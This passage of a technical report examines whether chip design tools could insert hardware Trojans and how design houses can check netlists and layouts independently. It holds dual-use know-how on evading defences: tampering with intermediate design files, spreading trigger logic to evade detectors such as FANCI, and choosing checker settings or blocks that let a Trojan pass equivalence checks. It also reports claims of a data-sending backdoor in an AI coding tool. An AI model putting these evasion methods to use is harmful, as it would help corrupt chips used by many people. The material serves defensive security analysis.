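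An Icarus developer quoted by Vieira and colleagues said such flaws survive because developers check for some invalid input but often assume "our users will not get too far from valid code". That assumption is reasonable when the users are engineers, but not when they include attackers.

An intruder who got in this way could edit the files that pass from one tool to the next. Sunkavilli, Zhang and Yu tried this with two sets of open-source tools, VTR and SymbiFlow, in *Analysis of Attack Surfaces and Practical Attack Examples in Open Source FPGA*. VTR detected the change when they edited only one of two related files, but accepted the design when they edited both to match. It rejected a table defining a circuit's logic if the table had extra rows, but not if rows were missing. They used these gaps to make a random-number generator produce only a few different values instead of 255. In SymbiFlow,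 they added a circuit that leaked an AES key from a working FPGA.

VTR checked only that its files were consistent, and Sunkavilli and colleagues say that catching the changed logic requires functional checks in other tools. They also suggest that tool developers encrypt the intermediate files. Encryption would make tampering harder for an outsider, but it would not protect against a malicious vendor and could shut out other companies' checking tools. Cosgrove and colleagues had a similar problem with Quartus, which they could not test partly because its current maker, Altera, encrypts some of its circuit elements.

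Flaws of this kind are still being found. An advisory of March 2, 2026, listed in *YosysHQ*, describes a flaw in the part of Yosys that reads BLIF, a netlist format that Sunkavilli and colleagues also tampered with. A malformed file can make Yosys write outside its allocated memory. According to releasealert.dev's *YosysHQ/yosys*, the flaw affects versions up to 0.62, and an exploit is public. The advisory rates it only 3.3 out of 10 because an attacker needs local access to the computer and the fault does not always occur.

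Teams that freeze their tool versions miss later fixes and keep any known security holes. They can reduce the risk by first opening files from outside suppliers on a separate computer with no access to the company's network or other designs.

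## Recorded incidents and government pressure on tool vendors

Nobody has publicly reported commercial chip design software inserting a malicious circuit into a customer's chip. Researchers have altered tools to do this in laboratories, and commercial tools have produced wrong netlists by accident.

Confirmed cases of hidden circuits in real chips are rare. Takshashila Institution's *A Survey of Chip Based Hardware Backdoors* (2024) attributes this to the difficulty of detecting well-designed ones. The best-known candidate is the ProASIC3, an FPGA made by Actel, later part of Microsemi. In *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods reported undocumented functions in its testing and debugging port. These functions gave access to the chip's configuration and were in the silicon itself, so tampered firmware could not explain them.

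Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip* suggests that a state may have had the backdoor put there, or that an engineer may have added it for testing without expecting outsiders to find it. Microsemi denied that it had designed the chip with a way to bypass its security. The testing explanation seems more likely, because test ports normally have functions that customers never see. Nothing points to a design tool, but examining the chip could not have shown which program or person added the functions. If a tool did cause a case like this, investigators might never trace it to the tool.

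### How much the silence is worth

The lack of known cases is only reassuring if a real case would probably have become public. Suppose someone starts with a 20% estimate that such an attack has happened, and *p* is the chance that the public would know about it by now:

```
estimate after hearing of no case = 0.2 × (1 − p) / (0.2 × (1 − p) + 0.8)

p = 90%:  about 2%
p = 30%:  about 15%
p = 5%:   about 19%
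```

For a crude attack that made many firms' chips fail, *p* would be high, because engineers at all those firms would look for the cause. For an untriggered Trojan aimed at one company, *p* might be close to zero. The lack of reported incidents is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread sabotage but almost none against a narrow attack.

Firms also have reasons to keep quiet. A design house that found extra gates before manufacture would probably assume the tool had a bug and report it privately to the vendor. If it suspected sabotage, going public could alarm its customers, and the vendor would have even more to lose from the publicity. Vendors are discreet even about ordinary bugs, as Cadence's secrecy about its own test results shows.

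A compromised supplier can stay in business for decades. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and weakened its products to read customers' messages. The company sold to more than 120 countries. Some customers became suspicious, but the full story only became public in 2020.

### Three compromised software tools

Attacks on other kinds of software give a better idea of how a corrupted tool spreads and how people find it.

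In 2015, someone put altered copies of Xcode, Apple's program for building iPhone apps, on a Chinese file-sharing service. Many developers in China used them because downloads from Apple were slow. The altered version, known as XcodeGhost, added code to every app it built that sent information about the phone to the attacker. The developers' source code did not contain this code. According to Apple emails that emerged in a later court case, 128 million people had downloaded affected apps. The attack was discovered after engineers in China noticed apps sending unusual network traffic.

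Intruders whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence compromised the system SolarWinds used to build Orion, its network monitoring software. They installed a program there that waited until Orion was compiling and briefly swapped in a malicious source file. SolarWinds signed the result and shipped it from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, but the intruders then broke into only about 100 companies and nine US agencies. The security firm FireEye discovered the attack that December while investigating a break-in at FireEye itself. Investigators have never publicly established how the intruders first got into SolarWinds.

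XZ Utils is a small open-source compression package that most versions of Linux include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning its maintainer's trust and gained permission to publish releases. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could let an attacker run commands on some Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March while investigating logins that were taking half a second too long. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

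Of these incidents, XcodeGhost most resembles a malicious synthesis tool, because the tool corrupted what it built while the source code stayed clean. It depended on developers using unofficial copies. A design house avoids that risk by buying its tools and downloading them from the vendor instead of running pirated copies.

The SolarWinds attack is the closest precedent for a compromised vendor. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens also ship compiled programs that customers cannot inspect, and a valid signature would show only that a release came from the vendor. The XZ backdoor is more directly relevant to Yosys, which also depends on trusted contributors. It also applies to commercial tools if they include open-source libraries or if a patient insider works for the vendor.

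All three attacks were detected through what the software did on a running computer or network. A corrupted synthesis tool could be much harder to notice, because it would only need to change a few gates in a file it was going to write anyway. However, design houses run equivalence checks on netlists, whereas app developers do not normally prove that a compiled program matches its source.

Late discovery would also do more harm in chip design. The corrupted version of Orion circulated for about nine months. If design teams freeze their tool versions for 18-month projects, as in the earlier example, a nine-month compromise would reach about half of all current projects. A design house cannot remove gates from chips it has already sold, whereas SolarWinds could send its customers a clean update.

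### Break-ins at the vendors

Synopsys (2015) announced that intruders had gained access in July 2015 to the web portal where customers download its software and licence files. The company noticed in October, closed the route they had used and hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate.

EEJournal's *Synopsys Hacked* (2015) reports that the breach affected the portal's software and licence areas, but not its separate area for support requests. Synopsys noticed because someone was downloading an unusually large number of licences. That looks more like software piracy than sabotage, although the company did not know the motive.

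Copying programs from a portal is much less serious than replacing them. Synopsys said the intruders had not accessed any customer design data in the portal and that it expected limited impact, but it did not say in its announcement whether they could have altered the programs. If they could, customers might have been installing a corrupted tool from the official site for up to three months. There is no sign that this happened.

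A later break-in lasted longer but involved email rather than the design tools. Handler (2026), a lawyer for Synopsys, told New Hampshire's attorney general that an intruder had access to a small number of company email accounts from June 17 to December 4, 2025. The emails may have contained personal information such as Social Security and bank account numbers. Email access could help an intruder impersonate an employee, but it does not itself provide access to the build system.

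Handler sent the letter because the emails contained a New Hampshire resident's personal information. A similar break-in that affected only a design tool might not require this kind of notice, because a corrupted netlist contains no personal information. In 2015, Mentor, now Siemens EDA, told EEJournal that it knew of no breaches and that its policy was to tell customers about any event that could compromise their data. Under such a policy, the public and customers whose data was safe could still be unaware of a breach.

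In 2026, a ransomware group called D1R claimed to have taken a Synopsys customer database with 40,000 entries through a flaw in a registration form. It also claimed to have used Synopsys data to reach design files at Bosch. Synopsys found no evidence for the claims, according to teiss' *Ransomware group claims breach of chip design firm Synopsys*, and Bosch declined to answer specific questions. Even if true, the claims involve stolen data, not altered tools.

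There is less public information about Cadence. Its annual filing, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2025), describes a programme intended to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its critical systems, but customers cannot easily check whether it does.

### Licences and what the tools report

A commercial design tool normally needs a licence key from the vendor to run. Synopsys has sued companies for using counterfeit keys, including the network equipment maker Ubiquiti in 2017. Its tools can also detect suspected piracy and report it to Synopsys over the internet.

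Some chip design tools contact the vendor to check licences. This is an ordinary way to protect software and does not change the customer's chip, but stolen design data might be harder to spot in the same traffic. Licensing could also help an attacker choose targets. If a corrupted tool could tell from the licence which company was using it, it could behave normally everywhere except at the target. The SolarWinds intruders were similarly selective, since having fewer victims gives fewer people a chance to discover an attack.

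The 2015 intruders could see which customers held Synopsys licences. EEJournal plays this down because so many companies use Synopsys somewhere in their design process. That is reasonable for customer names alone, but a list of the products each company licenses would help an attacker more, because it could show which firms also had a rival's checking tools.

Disconnecting design computers from the internet would stop them from sending data to the vendor or to an attacker. But if engineers installed a corrupted release from a disk, the tool could still alter a netlist without a connection.

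### The 2025 export stop

Governments can also reach customers through the vendors. In 2025, the US government did so openly, by cutting off supply.

On May 23, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Cadence that it needed a licence to export most of its design software and technology to China (company account, quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence restoring access for affected customers as BIS rescinds license notice*). The requirement also covered transfers within China and sales to Chinese military users anywhere. Synopsys received a letter on May 29 and suspended its financial forecasts the same day (Synopsys, 2025). Siemens confirmed that BIS had contacted it too.

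These appear to have been "is informed" letters, which BIS uses to impose licence requirements on individual companies. Kirkland & Ellis (2025), a law firm, explains that a recipient must comply and that BIS treats a violation like any other breach of export rules. BIS can therefore act against a few companies without first publishing a general rule. It could restrict Siemens EDA despite the company's German ownership because much of the business is the former Mentor Graphics, an American company.

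Within days, by May 29, a Chinese chip design company could no longer download Cadence's software or Siemens's Calibre, though it could still access Synopsys's software, according to a source at the company cited in Caixin Global's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025). An AI-generated digest published with the article adds that existing licences still worked. If so, engineers could keep using the versions they had but could not get fixes or new releases.

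The restrictions ended during trade negotiations. Caixin Global's *US Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025) describes talks in London in early June and a framework agreement later that month. BIS withdrew the restrictions on Synopsys and Cadence on July 2, 40 days after its letter to Cadence, and Siemens confirmed the next day that it had also received notice. Synopsys expected to restore full support within three business days, according to a letter to employees reported by TrendForce.

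The episode shows that one government can quickly change what all three vendors deliver to a whole country, but it is not evidence that any government has tampered with the tools. Every affected customer could see that downloads had been cut off, and the vendors announced it to their investors. A secret order to alter a tool would need engineers to write the change and everyone involved to keep quiet.

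Export law lets the US government forbid a sale but does not give it a general power to rewrite a product, so forcing a vendor to alter its software would need a different legal basis. The government tested a related power in 2016, when a court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so the courts never settled whether the government had that power. An intelligence agency could avoid the legal problem by recruiting an employee or breaking into a vendor's build system. Moving to Chinese tools would not remove the risk of state pressure, since China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

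### Cadence's sales to a military university

On July 28, 2025, less than four weeks after the export stop ended, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate US export controls. The customer was China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which answers to the country's top military body. The US had restricted exports to NUDT in February 2015 because it believed the university's supercomputers supported nuclear weapons research.

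The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* describes 56 unlicensed sales and loans between 2015 and 2020, worth $45.3 million in total. Most of that was hardware for testing chip designs, and design software sold on its own accounted for only $2.6 million.

Cadence's Chinese subsidiary recorded its customer, the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), as the Central South CAD Center, at a nonexistent address that closely resembled one on NUDT's campus. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the head of sales in China told colleagues to use this name in English and to write NUDT only in Chinese characters. Employees in China hid the real customer from the company's export compliance staff, though some senior managers outside China also had clues to its identity.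 One vice president wrote in 2016 that the customer designed chips for China's TianHe supercomputer.

Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million across the criminal and civil cases, after payments in one were credited toward the other. The plea agreement needed a federal judge's approval.

The case concerns who received the tools, and nothing in it suggests that Cadence altered them. It does show that employees at a major vendor could hide serious misconduct for about five years from the people responsible for preventing it. Hiding malicious code from other engineers would be different and probably harder, but the case is a reason not to assume that a vendor knows everything its staff are doing.

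Because of a mistake in the download system, Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron could still download Cadence software between 2016 and 2021, after the US had restricted exports to them. They did not receive the keys to unlock most of it, which limited the damage. However, a key controls only whether a tool runs and does not prove that the program is genuine.

The prosecution is also slight evidence that the US had not tampered with Cadence's tools. If US intelligence had corrupted them, a Chinese military university would have been an ideal target, and the government would have had a reason to let the sales continue. But agencies keep secrets from one another, so export investigators might not have known about such an operation.

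### Chinese warnings about foreign backdoors

Chinese officials have warned in general terms about backdoors in foreign technology. On July 21, 2025, the Ministry of State Security said that imported chips, software and smart devices might contain access points added at the initial design stage, according to World Trade Scanner's *China Warns of Security Risks from Bad Actor ‘Back Doors’* (2025). The ministry also warned that attackers could add backdoors through software updates, as Chinascope reports, and urged organisations handling classified information to use Chinese chips and operating systems.

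Both warnings could apply to design tools, but the reported statements don't mention any of the three vendors or include an example of a malicious circuit. Later that month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 AI chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

In July 2026, Chinese officials issued a more specific alert about Claude Code, an AI programming tool from the US company Anthropic. They said that a backdoor could send users' locations and identifying information to Anthropic without their consent, according to CNA's *China warns of 'security backdoor' in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). Bork (2026), in *China warnt vor „Hintertür“ in Claude Code*, reports that the alert concerned older versions and that Anthropic described the feature as a protective mechanism it had since removed. The dispute was part of a wider conflict over model theft and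 access restrictions. Licence reporting in chip design tools could provoke a similar dispute, because a foreign government may consider it spying even if the vendor considers it protection against misuse.

China wants its companies to buy domestic design software, so it would have strong reasons to publicise a malicious circuit if it found that an American tool had inserted one. Its engineers have also used the three vendors' tools for years. For both reasons, China's silence about these tools is more informative than a private company's. Even so, it might keep such a discovery secret to study the attack or to avoid alarming domestic chip firms that still need the tools.

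## Tests of independent checks from design code to netlist

If a logic synthesis tool added a Trojan to a chip, the design house would have its best chance of noticing right after synthesis, when it compares the netlist with the RTL. This comparison can find triggers that no realistic amount of simulation would hit. How well it protects the chip depends on how engineers set it up and who wrote the checking program.

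### How an equivalence check works

An equivalence checker first pairs each register in the RTL with one in the netlist, mostly by name, and also pairs the inputs and outputs. The research tool in *EquivFusion* (2026) stops with an error unless the inputs and outputs of both versions match in number, name and type.

Pairing the registers lets the checker compare only the blocks of gates that have no memory. If every pair holds equal bits now and the gates in both versions compute equal next bits, the pairs will still agree after every later clock tick.

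Consider one such block, with three inputs. An honest tool could build it from an inverter and two NAND gates. A malicious tool adds a trigger gate that outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 1, and an XOR gate that then flips the block's output:

```
RTL:      out1    = (a and b) or c
netlist:  trigger = a and b and c
          out2    = ((a nand b) nand (not c)) xor trigger
miter:    differ  = out1 xor out2
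```

The last line describes a miter, a circuit that exists only inside the checker and outputs 1 when the two versions disagree. If a block has several outputs, the checker compares each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate and joins the results with OR gates, as *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026) explains. A single wire then shows whether any outputs differ.

| a | b | c | RTL | Altered netlist | differ |
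|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** |

The checker uses a SAT solver to search for an input that makes `differ` equal 1. Here the solver finds a = 1, b = 1, c = 1, and the checker reports this as a counterexample. Anyone can confirm it by working out both versions' outputs for that input. Without the extra gates, the outputs would match for every input, so the solver would return "unsatisfiable" and the block would pass.

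With three inputs, trying all eight rows works just as well as using the solver. The solver is better when the trigger fires only on one particular 128-bit value. Once the solver has established that the rest of the block matches, `differ` can be 1 only if the trigger gate outputs 1. That gate is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, so the solver can work backwards to all 128 bits without guessing any of them.

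Most of the effort goes into showing that the rest of the design matches. *ReVEAL* (2025) describes a common method called SAT sweeping. The checker simulates both versions to find wires that always seem to have the same value as each other, then proves them equal pair by pair, working from the inputs towards the outputs. It merges each proven pair into a single wire, which makes the next proof easier.

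*ReVEAL* also covers multipliers, which are often hard to check. A machine-learning model predicts which standard design the synthesis tool used for each of a multiplier's three stages. The checker then compares the netlist with an already verified multiplier that uses those designs. Nobody has to trust the model, because a wrong prediction only makes the comparison harder.

### What the check can miss

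An equivalence check cannot reveal a Trojan that is already in the RTL, and it can miss changes to behaviour that the RTL leaves unspecified, as in Fern's experiments.

Engineers can make the checker miss more differences by setting it to ignore certain situations. Popryho and colleagues did this to create test cases for Trojan detectors. After adding a Trojan-like pattern to a netlist, they compared it with the original while holding the trigger at its inactive value, and kept only the patterns that passed. In the worked example, holding `trigger` at 0 would make `out2` the same as `out1`, so the solver would find no difference.

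No design house would knowingly hide a Trojan this way, but teams have ordinary reasons to use similar settings. Factory test circuitry is usually missing from the RTL, so engineers commonly hold the test-mode signal at "off" during the comparison, as Popryho and colleagues did. The comparison would then miss a Trojan that acts only in test mode. An attacker who could edit the checker's script could also add a harmful setting in a single line.

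Pairing the wrong registers is more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide a Trojan, because the next values of unrelated registers normally differ. Unmatched registers are a greater concern. The Trust-Hub Trojan that waits for four AES inputs needs four flip-flops that are not in the RTL, and the checker would list them as unmatched. But synthesis tools that haven't been tampered with also copy registers to speed up a design, so engineers may expect a long list and approve it without much thought. The comparison should still fail at the output that leaks the key, because the checker lets an unmatched register hold any value. Engineers would therefore have to dismiss both warnings to miss this Trojan.

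A corrupted checker could also falsely report success. As with a model checker, a design house can test for this by planting a fault in a copy of the netlist, though a checker that hid only certain changes would still pass this test.

### Choosing a checker

The most convenient way to check a Design Compiler netlist is with Formality, which Synopsys designed to handle all of Design Compiler's default optimisations. Design Compiler records the changes it makes, such as moving registers, in a guide file, which Formality uses to set up the comparison. Synopsys says this allowed a team at the chipmaker STMicroelectronics to verify a design without giving up any optimisations.

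The drawback is that the tool being checked helps to set up the check. This would be harmless if Formality proved every recorded change before relying on it, because a false entry would then only waste time. Synopsys' *Formality Equivalence Checking* refers to "independent guidance based verification", but customers cannot read Formality's code to confirm how independent the verification is.

Checking the netlist with Conformal means an attacker would have to corrupt products from two companies, but it is likely to take more work. Cadence's *Transforming Equivalence Checking with Conformal AI Studio* (2025) describes comparisons that the tool fails to finish, which engineers can then spend days resolving by hand. Under deadline pressure, a team might check those blocks in Synopsys's Formality instead, with the guide file. An attacker who expected this could put the Trojan in a block that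 Conformal was unlikely to finish comparing.

Siemens also offers a checker that compares RTL with a netlist. According to Siemens' *FormalPro*, this takes minutes or hours, while simulation would take days or weeks. A design house that uses Synopsys for synthesis and Cadence for layout could buy its checker from Siemens, which supplied neither tool.

Yosys is the free, open-source option. *Yosys+nextpnr* (2019) explains that Yosys reads the common features of Verilog-2005 and passes logic optimisation to another open-source program, ABC. Engineers usually write the RTL for AI chips in the newer SystemVerilog, so a team may need an extra program to translate it first. A fault in that program could affect the result.

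*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) used Yosys to check a small processor that AI agents had designed. The design flow, LibreLane, also uses Yosys for synthesis, so a corrupted copy of Yosys could in principle have altered the netlist and then approved it. Yosys would be a more independent check on a netlist from Synopsys's Design Compiler.

| Checker | Different supplier from Design Compiler? | Published scale or speed | Source |
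|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | No | Up to five times faster when it shares the work among computers | Synopsys |
| Conformal | Yes | Designs with billions of gates, checked in blocks | Cadence |
| FormalPro | Yes | Designs with millions of gates | Siemens |
| Yosys | Yes | A processor with 902 flip-flops in its first submitted version | Hickey |

The vendors' figures are marketing claims, so they do not show which checker is best. Cadence also advertises software that handles billions of gates and other cells at once, but that claim is about checking a chip's power design. Commercial checkers are built for far larger designs than the one Hickey checked with Yosys. For a whole AI accelerator, a rival vendor's checker is the realistic choice today, though open-source tools could provide a second check on a few sensitive blocks.

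### Proofs that a small program can recheck

A design house doesn't have to trust a checker that proves its answers. Anyone can test a counterexample, but an answer of "unsatisfiable", meaning that no counterexample exists, comes with nothing to test, so a mistake could go unnoticed. Many modern solvers can therefore write out a proof that a much simpler program can check.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with four rules about two bits:

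```
1.  x or y
2.  x or not y
3.  not x or y
4.  not x or not y

5.  x must be 1       if x were 0, rule 1 would force y = 1, which breaks rule 2
6.  contradiction     x = 1, so rule 3 forces y = 1, which breaks rule 4
```

The solver has to find steps 5 and 6. It also records, in a format called LRAT, which rules each step uses and in what order, so the program that rechecks the proof never has to search. This keeps the program simple enough for its developers to prove mathematically that it never accepts an invalid proof.

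Philipp's project found errors in four solvers, including the widely used Z3, that made them return "unsatisfiable" when a solution existed. These errors are a good reason not to trust solvers' results without checking them. The project also found faults in three programs for checking proofs.

AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all of Philipp's code and proofs. A human reviewed the specifications, which define what each checker must guarantee, but not the code. The LRAT checker accepted all 206 valid proofs in one collection, the largest of which was 4.6 gigabytes. On a laptop it ran about as fast as a leading unverified checker on one processor core and more than twice as fast on eight. Different agents wrote a second LRAT checker, which gave the same answers in 14,555 test cases. Neither checker accepted any of the roughly 3,200 false proofs among those cases.

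The formal verification of an early version of the checker did not cover its choice of final message. Swapping two commands at the end made the program print "verified" whenever it rejected a proof, yet the altered program still passed verification. Philipp then extended the verification to cover this choice, but the few lines that print the message are still trusted without proof.

A design house could use this method on a chip by building the miter, running any fast solver on it, even one from someone the design house doesn't trust, and rechecking the proof with a verified program. *EquivFusion* can already export miters in standard formats that other companies' solvers read.

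The weak point is the translation from RTL and netlist into the solver's rules. If a corrupted translator left out the trigger gate, the solver would produce a valid proof about the wrong circuit. Philipp found an accidental case of this, in which a solver's proofs were valid but addressed a different problem from the one it was given. Two independently written translators would help if the design house compared their output.

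Registers that synthesis has moved need another kind of proof. For example, a synthesis tool may replace registers a and b in front of an AND gate in the RTL with a single register c behind it. Neither a nor b then has a matching register in the netlist, but the rule "c = a AND b" connects the two versions. A checker can use a set of such rules as a proof if they hold at the start, remain true after every clock tick and guarantee equal outputs. Finding the right rules can be difficult, but a solver can confirm them with only three checks, one for each condition.

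Seufert and Scholl (*Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling*, 2026) built a checker that finds these rules and gives them to a separate program to confirm. It verified all 21 benchmark circuits in which the synthesis tool had only moved registers. When the tool had also rewritten the gates, their checker and ABC, which produces no such proof, each failed to verify a few circuits within an hour, including one that connects a chip to a PCI bus, on which both failed. The separate program confirmed nearly all the proofs in under ten seconds, and the slowest took seven and a half minutes. Seufert and Scholl know of no other dedicated equivalence checker that provides proofs, so this protection is probably not yet available for full commercial designs.

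Rechecking also makes AI-written solvers usable. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, had an AI agent write a separate SAT solver for each of 189 families of problems, at an average cost of $37. The solvers were on average 12 times faster than the best of four past competition winners, or five times faster once the time for checking answers was included. They matched or beat those winners on 64% of the families, so a design house would have to test whether the method helped with its own circuits. If a specialist solver failed, the design house would lose time, but the failure could not let a Trojan through, because a verified checker would reject a false proof.

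### Verified compilers and proofs about designs

Researchers can prove once that a synthesis tool always preserves a design's behaviour, rather than checking each netlist. *Formal Verification of Hardware Synthesis* (2013) describes an early compiler of this kind for a small hardware language called Fe-Si. The compiler and its proof are written in Coq, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

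Lutsig, which Andreas Lööw published in 2021, translates a subset of Verilog into netlists for FPGAs with a similar guarantee. Vericert, which Herklotz and colleagues published the same year, provides such a guarantee for high-level synthesis. Design houses need it most there because they have no trusted RTL for comparison. On standard numerical programs, Vericert's circuits were about ten times slower than those from an ordinary tool, or about twice as slow when the programs contained no division. That slowdown would be unacceptable for an AI accelerator's main arithmetic but might be tolerable for a small security block.

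A verified compiler prevents accidental errors very well. To guard against sabotage, its customers still need to know that the installed program matches the source code the proof covers. Since the source of both tools is public, they can rebuild the program themselves and use Wheeler's method to look for a corrupted software compiler.

AI agents are reducing the work such proofs take. In five weeks, Hickey and a group of agents produced a verified compiler, a simple operating system and the small processor. The agents used Lean, another program that checks mathematical proofs, and no human wrote any of the RTL. In the first submitted version of the chip, only 288 of the 902 flip-flops came from RTL that Lean had checked, and the agents wrote the RTL for the rest directly. The steps from the Verilog to the netlist relied on Yosys, because Hickey found no public, general-purpose program for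 translating Verilog into Lean.

*Rtl2lean* (2026) describes a translator from SystemVerilog to Lean that may help close this gap. It uses a language model to suggest intermediate results, which Lean then checks, and it produced 403 proven theorems about six designs. That count is weak evidence of security, because a theorem helps only if it rules out something an attacker would want.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) found that agents still fell short when they had to write and prove whole software projects. Philipp's checkers, three months later, show how much agents can now do when a human sets the goals and other agents attack the results. Those attacks were essential. Independent reviewers rejected one of the project's specifications four times, each time after the agents' own tests had reported complete success.

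Proofs can also check the netlist without comparing it to RTL. *EDA Tools Trust Evaluation Through Security Property Proofs* examines Design Compiler's netlist for an AES circuit. It extends an earlier method in which the seller of a circuit block supplies proofs with it. The buyer can recheck the proofs on the netlist, so the method also works for blocks that arrive without RTL. But the proofs cover only the properties someone chose to state. For example, a proof that the key never reaches an output would not detect a Trojan that only slows the chip.

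### Searching for suspicious logic

When a design house has no trustworthy version to compare with, it can search for circuits that look like Trojans. UCI, which Matthew Hicks and colleagues introduced in 2010, looks for pairs of wires that have gates between them but carried the same value throughout the design's ordinary tests. Those gates had no effect during the tests, so they might belong to a Trojan that never triggered. They might equally belong to an error-handling feature that nobody tested, so the number of false alarms depends on how thorough the tests are. In 2011, Cynthia Sturton and colleagues built malicious circuits that UCI missed because every such pair of wires differed at some point in the tests.

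FANCI, from Adam Waksman and colleagues in 2013, estimates, without tests, how often each input of a small piece of logic affects the result. In a trigger that fires on one 128-bit value, changing a single input bit changes the result only if the other 127 bits already match, which happens in one of 2¹²⁷ cases. FANCI flags inputs with so little influence, but some legitimate circuits also contain them, such as one that compares two long addresses.

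A year later, Jie Zhang and colleagues showed how to evade FANCI with a method called DeTrust. Their Trojans spread the comparison over many clock cycles and store the partial results in flip-flops. If the trigger checks only four bits at a time, each bit affects the result in one of eight cases, which looks ordinary. An equivalence check should still find such a Trojan if a synthesis tool added it, but FANCI might not detect one in RTL that the design house had bought.

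Newer detectors are trained on examples. Popryho and colleagues tested three of them, HW2VEC, Netwise and NetVGE, on seven designs, the largest with 1.78 million nodes and 9.68 million connections. The detectors had been trained on circuits from Trust-Hub, most of which have thousands or tens of thousands of gates.

HW2VEC flagged rarely active logic in the smallest design but could not identify the trigger, and it could not process the four largest designs. Netwise was less sensitive on those four. NetVGE did best, but its overall accuracy was only 49 to 70%, and like Netwise it highlighted parts of the affected areas without finding the exact trigger. Members of the same research group had developed both Netwise and NetVGE, so they had little incentive to show either tool performing poorly.

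Training on larger designs might improve these results, but false alarms would remain a problem because a Trojan could occupy so little of a real chip. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of the largest test design, engineers would have about 1,780 false alarms to investigate. Detectors can help engineers decide where to look first, but a clean result is weak evidence that a netlist is safe.

### Checking circuits inside the chip

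To catch a Trojan when it acts, *TPAD* adds two circuits to each block it protects. A predictor uses the block's inputs to calculate a few check bits that the correct output should have, and a checker calculates the same bits from the actual output. If the two sets of bits differ, the chip raises an alarm.

Each check bit records whether a certain group of output bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. If a Trojan flips many output bits at random, each check bit has about a 50% chance of staying the same, so with *r* check bits the chance of missing the error is about 0.5^*r*. *TPAD* measured the cost on OpenRISC, an open-source processor:

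| Check bits | Extra area | Extra power | Chance of detecting an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 114% | 34% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 131% | 43% | 96.8% |
| 8 | 157% | 60% | 99.6% |

Even three check bits should soon expose a Trojan that keeps corrupting results. If each error has an independent 12.5% chance of going unnoticed, the chance of missing ten errors in a row is about one in a billion. Eight bits are more useful against a Trojan that needs only one wrong result, such as a result that grants administrator rights to a program.

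An attacker who knew the groups could flip two bits in the same group and leave the check bit unchanged. *TPAD* therefore chooses the groups at random and hides them with switchboxes, each of which connects two wires straight or crossed. The owner sets the switchboxes after manufacture. With 64 switchboxes behind each check bit, an attacker who could guess each setting with 95% confidence would get them all right less than 4% of the time. Synthesis tools process the original circuits before the switchboxes go in, so *TPAD* still needs its separate design runs to protect against those tools.

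Special-purpose circuits can use checks that need less extra chip area. For a data compressor, *TPAD* decompresses the result and compares it with the original data. For a signal-processing engine that calculates Fourier transforms, *TPAD* compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a weighted sum of the outputs. This second check added 4% to the area, and protecting the chip's connections added another 3.4%. The check caught 99% of simulated changes to the engine's logic.

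A similar shortcut exists for multiplying matrices, the main task of an AI accelerator. To check that A × B = C, the chip can multiply both sides by a random column of numbers and compare the results, as the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed in the 1970s. Multiplying two 128 × 128 matrices in the usual way takes about 2.1 million multiplications, while the check takes about 49,000, or 2.3% as many. But the check has to allow for rounding errors, which are larger with the low-precision numbers that AI chips often use. A Trojan could introduce small errors within that allowance undetected.

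*TPAD* also cannot detect a Trojan that leaks data without changing any output, for example by varying the chip's power use or transmitting through a hidden radio. An equivalence check could miss such a Trojan too.

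## Tests of independent checks on layout, timing and finished chips

An equivalence check covers the netlist, not the layout that the foundry manufactures. To find a Trojan that a place-and-route tool has added only to the layout, engineers need to know what circuit the layout contains. The layout versus schematic (LVS) check determines this.

### How LVS turns shapes into a circuit

*LVS Introduction*, in the manual for the open-source layout program KLayout, uses a two-transistor inverter as its example. In the layout file, the inverter consists only of shapes on numbered layers. One layer shows the active silicon, where current can flow, and another shows the polysilicon strips that switch the current on and off. Other layers show the metal wires and the contacts and vias that join them.

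The program finds transistors by looking for shapes that overlap. There is a transistor wherever polysilicon crosses active silicon, and further layers show whether it is p-type or n-type. For a p-type transistor, the rules are:

```
p-type area       = active and n-well and p-plus
switching region  = p-type area and polysilicon
two ends          = p-type area minus switching region
```

Next, the program traces the wires. Shapes that touch on one metal layer form a single wire, and a via joins it to a wire on the next layer. For the inverter, this gives:

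| Transistor | Switched by | Connects | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-type | Input | Power and output | 1.5 µm |
| n-type | Input | Ground and output | 0.9 µm |

This is a netlist of transistors instead of gates. The program then compares it with a reference netlist, which should have the same transistors connected in the same way. If the reference lists gates, LVS software first replaces each one with its transistors from the library.

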